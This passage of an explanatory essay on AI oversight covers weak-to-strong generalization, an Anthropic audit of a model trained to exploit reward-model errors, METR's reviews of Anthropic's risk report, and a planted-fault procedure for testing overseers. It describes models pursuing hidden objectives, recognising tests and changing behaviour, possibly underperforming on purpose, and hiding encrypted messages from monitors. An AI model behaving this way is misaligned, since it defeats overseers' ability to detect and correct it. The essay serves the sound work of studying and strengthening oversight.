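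Burns and colleagues found that a GPT-4-level model supervised by a GPT-2-level model could recover a substantial part of the gap. But when they trained models to predict which chatbot answers people prefer, the task closest to rating an agent, the stronger model recovered only about a tenth of the gap.

A student can outperform the supervisor it learns from, depending on the kind of mistakes the supervisor makes. Suppose a supervisor labels 1,000 essays as good or bad and gets 200 wrong. If the mistakes are random, no simple rule reproduces them, and a student that works out what makes an essay good will label those 200 correctly. But if all 200 are disguised copies that the supervisor took for original work, the rule "an essay is good if it reads well" can fit every label. A student that learns this rule scores 80%, the same as its supervisor.

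*On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) studies simple mathematical models in which the student outperforms its teacher. In one, the teacher overfits noise in its data, and a student regularized more strongly toward simple solutions partly filters out that noise. In another, the student learns from the teacher which easy features matter for the task, then adds harder ones from its broader pretraining.

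How long the student trains can also matter. According to *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), one explanation for these gains is that researchers stop training before the student has fully absorbed the teacher's errors. A developer should therefore test the student at several points during training, not only at the end. Burns and colleagues also added a term to the training objective that strengthens the student's confidence in its own predictions. This helps when the student's answer is better than the label, but it could also entrench mistakes the student started with.

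The supervisor's accuracy is a poor guide to how much a student will gain. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) gives the example of a student with 60% accuracy that learns from a supervisor with 70% accuracy and ends up at 75%. This is possible if they know different things. Suppose that, out of 100 questions, both get the same 45 right. Then at least one of them is right on 85, which leaves the student room to reach 75. If the supervisor knows everything the student knows, at least one of them is right on only 70.

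The paper tested 12 pairs of models on 15 language tasks and found larger gains when the supervisor and student were less similar. It also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. This is a problem for a developer who wants to use one recent model to rate another.

*Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) extends this argument by analyzing mathematically how a student learns from several supervisors. The student inherits some of its supervisors' errors and filters out others. A developer who knows exactly how large the supervisors' errors are and how they overlap may therefore still not know which supervisor is best for a given student, and may need some correctly labeled examples to find out. In the essay example, a rater who makes 250 random mistakes could be a better teacher than one who makes 200 mistakes that all involve disguised copies.

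A high PGR can hide this kind of failure. Suppose the supervisor scores 60%, the student 85% and the ceiling model 90%, so the PGR is 83%. The five points between the student and the ceiling could all be disguised copies, in which case the student has learned nothing about plagiarism. Developers should calculate PGR separately for each kind of fault they care about.

The setting also leaves out part of the informed oversight problem. The weak supervisor labels a fixed set of examples, while an agent in training can seek out outputs that its overseer overrates. A student only somewhat stronger than its supervisor may also find the supervisor's errors hard to predict, whereas a much more capable agent might predict them easily, like the human simulator in the diamond example, and fit the flawed labels perfectly.

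### Audits of models with a planted objective

In weak-to-strong experiments, the student has no hidden aim. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model one in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). A "red team" trained the model to do whatever it believed the reward models used in RLHF would rate highly, even when it knew users wouldn't want it. Four "blue teams" then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it.

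To create this objective, the red team first trained the model on invented documents describing 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as preferring recipes with chocolate even where it doesn't belong. The team then trained the model to exploit 47 of these errors. The model also exploited the other five, along with new errors that it learned about only during testing. This suggests that it had learned a general aim instead of 47 separate habits.

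The result is a good stand-in for an agent that knows its overseer's blind spots. For example, the agent knows that a recipe with unwanted chocolate gets a higher rating than it deserves. The investigators here had to work out what to look for, whereas the observer role's test sets covered kinds of misconduct that researchers had defined in advance.

Three of the four teams found the objective. They had access to the model's weights and training data, and their methods included examining its internal features, trying to provoke revealing behaviour and searching the data. The fourth team failed. It could only send the model requests and read its answers. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, later released a similar model for other researchers to study. Attempts to expose that model's objective through conversation alone also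 fail.

Only one team lacked the extra access, so its failure could partly reflect skill or luck, but the replication supports the same conclusion. Developers should therefore give auditors more than chat access. Auditors with less access than the developer can still find problems, but if they find none, that is much weaker evidence that there are none.

The search of the training data probably makes auditing look easier than it is, because the red team had put documents there that practically explained what was wrong with the model. If an agent picked up a similar aim from ordinary ratings, there would be no such documents, and the evidence would be spread over many small rewards. The teams also knew there was something to find. Because they all investigated the same model, the game didn't measure how often auditors would report a hidden objective in a harmless model.

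### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Nobody has an answer key for a model that a company actually uses. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the company's models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that it doesn't know about. The report bases this on experience with earlier models, experience with training processes that researchers designed to produce misalignment, an analysis of how the company trained the current models, and tests of their behaviour. It also argues that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they conceal.

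In October, the evaluation group METR published its assessment of this part of the report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR's best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was indeed low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave less weight to safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk.

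Limited capabilities are easier to rely on than alignment training or safeguards, because if a model couldn't carry out a catastrophic plan, it matters less whether its good behaviour in tests reflects its real aims. Relying on alignment training requires tests that would expose a hidden aim, and relying on safeguards requires monitoring that would detect an attempt to act on one. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, Jurkovic and colleagues thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research* describes similar admissions in a stock market filing from the same month, in which Anthropic wrote that its monitoring doesn't cover every deployment and may miss subtle misbehaviour.

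How much a clean result should reassure us depends on how likely the assessment was to detect a dangerous model, which the result itself doesn't show. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous hidden aim, and that an assessment clears 95% of harmless models. A clean result lowers that chance to about 8.6% if the assessment would also clear 80% of dangerous models, and to about 1.2% if it would clear only 10% of them.

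This problem is worse if the model can tell when it is being tested. Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, reports that Anthropic's models sometimes recognised evaluations and changed their behaviour. Anthropic thinks this could happen more often than its researchers realise, because their measurements are imperfect. More tests of the same kind would help little, because a model that recognises one may recognise them all.

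METR has had such doubts for at least a year. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) also found the risk low partly because Claude Opus 4 had limited capabilities, and warned that misaligned reasoning could go unnoticed. In March 2026, METR (2026) questioned whether Anthropic's alignment assessment of Opus 4.6 was sensitive enough, because the model might recognise tests.

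The argument from limited capabilities gets weaker with each generation of models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found in November that capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. The same month, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. Capability test results also depend on a model's aims, because a model could deliberately do badly.

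The October review also has limits. Jurkovic and colleagues based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, though it made no redactions and the reviewers didn't change any conclusions. The review is an expert judgement about the evidence, and nobody has checked it against a known answer. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that the field has no settled methods for measuring this kind of risk. For instance, when a model scores well on an alignment benchmark, outsiders can't easily tell whether training made it safer or taught it to do well on the benchmark.

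### A procedure for testing an overseer

A developer can combine these designs to test an overseer before and during training:

1. Collect outputs of known quality and plant a fault in half of them. Use several kinds of fault, including some that leave no trace in the agent's records. People who didn't design the overseer's checks should invent some of them.
2. Mix these outputs into the overseer's normal work, with the usual time limits and information. Record how many faults the overseer catches and how many sound outputs it wrongly flags.
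3. Repeat the test with more information, such as logs, source files or a decoder that reads the agent's activations. If the overseer now catches many more faults, it lacked information. If it doesn't, it may lack skill or time, or the new information may not contain the relevant fact.
4. At regular points in training, take a random sample of the agent's own outputs and another sample of its highest-rated ones. Have people with the full record, the sources and enough time establish how good they really are, then compare this with the ratings.
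5. Keep these verdicts out of the agent's rewards. Don't use them again and again to choose between versions of the agent either, because that selects for versions that happen to do well on the check.

Planting more faults puts a tighter limit on the overseer's possible miss rate. An overseer that catches all of 50 planted faults could still miss up to about 6% of faults of that kind. If it catches all of 300, that limit falls to about 1%.

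If an AI model does the grading, someone has to check its verdicts too. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports that Anthropic advises comparing AI graders with human experts, stating the statistical uncertainty and recording the test settings so that others can repeat the test. Anthropic also warns against tests that measure the wrong thing. A model that refuses every conversation about suicide would score well on a test that counts refusals, but it would fail people who need help. Similarly, an overseer that flags everything would score perfectly on a test that counts only how many planted faults it catches.

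Step 4 is essential because planted faults don't change as the agent learns. The invented results below are for an overseer that always approves 95% of good outputs.

| | Start of training | Halfway | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs the overseer approves | 60% | 70% | 79% |
| Outputs that are really good | 50% | 58% | 55% |
| Planted faults caught | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Agent's own faults caught | 75% | 65% | 40% |

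The overseer is as good at catching planted faults at the end of training as it was at the start, but the agent now makes other faults that the overseer misses more often. In the second half of training, approval keeps rising while true quality falls. A single test before training would not have revealed this change. The developer should go back to the agent's halfway version, find out what the overseer missed in the later outputs, and plant faults of that kind in the next test.

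Passing the test shows that the overseer catches the kinds of fault tested, at roughly the measured rate, when the agent behaves as it did during the test. If the agent can recognise the samples in step 4, it may behave better on them than elsewhere, so the developer should draw them from ordinary work without announcing it. A more capable agent, or the same agent after further training, needs a new test.

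No such test can catch every fault. Researchers can hide an encrypted message in a cat picture with their own key and confirm that the overseer doesn't notice it, but they can't count the messages that an agent has hidden with a key they don't have. The people who establish the true value in step 4 would miss those messages too, so the ratings would match the held-out values even though both were wrong.
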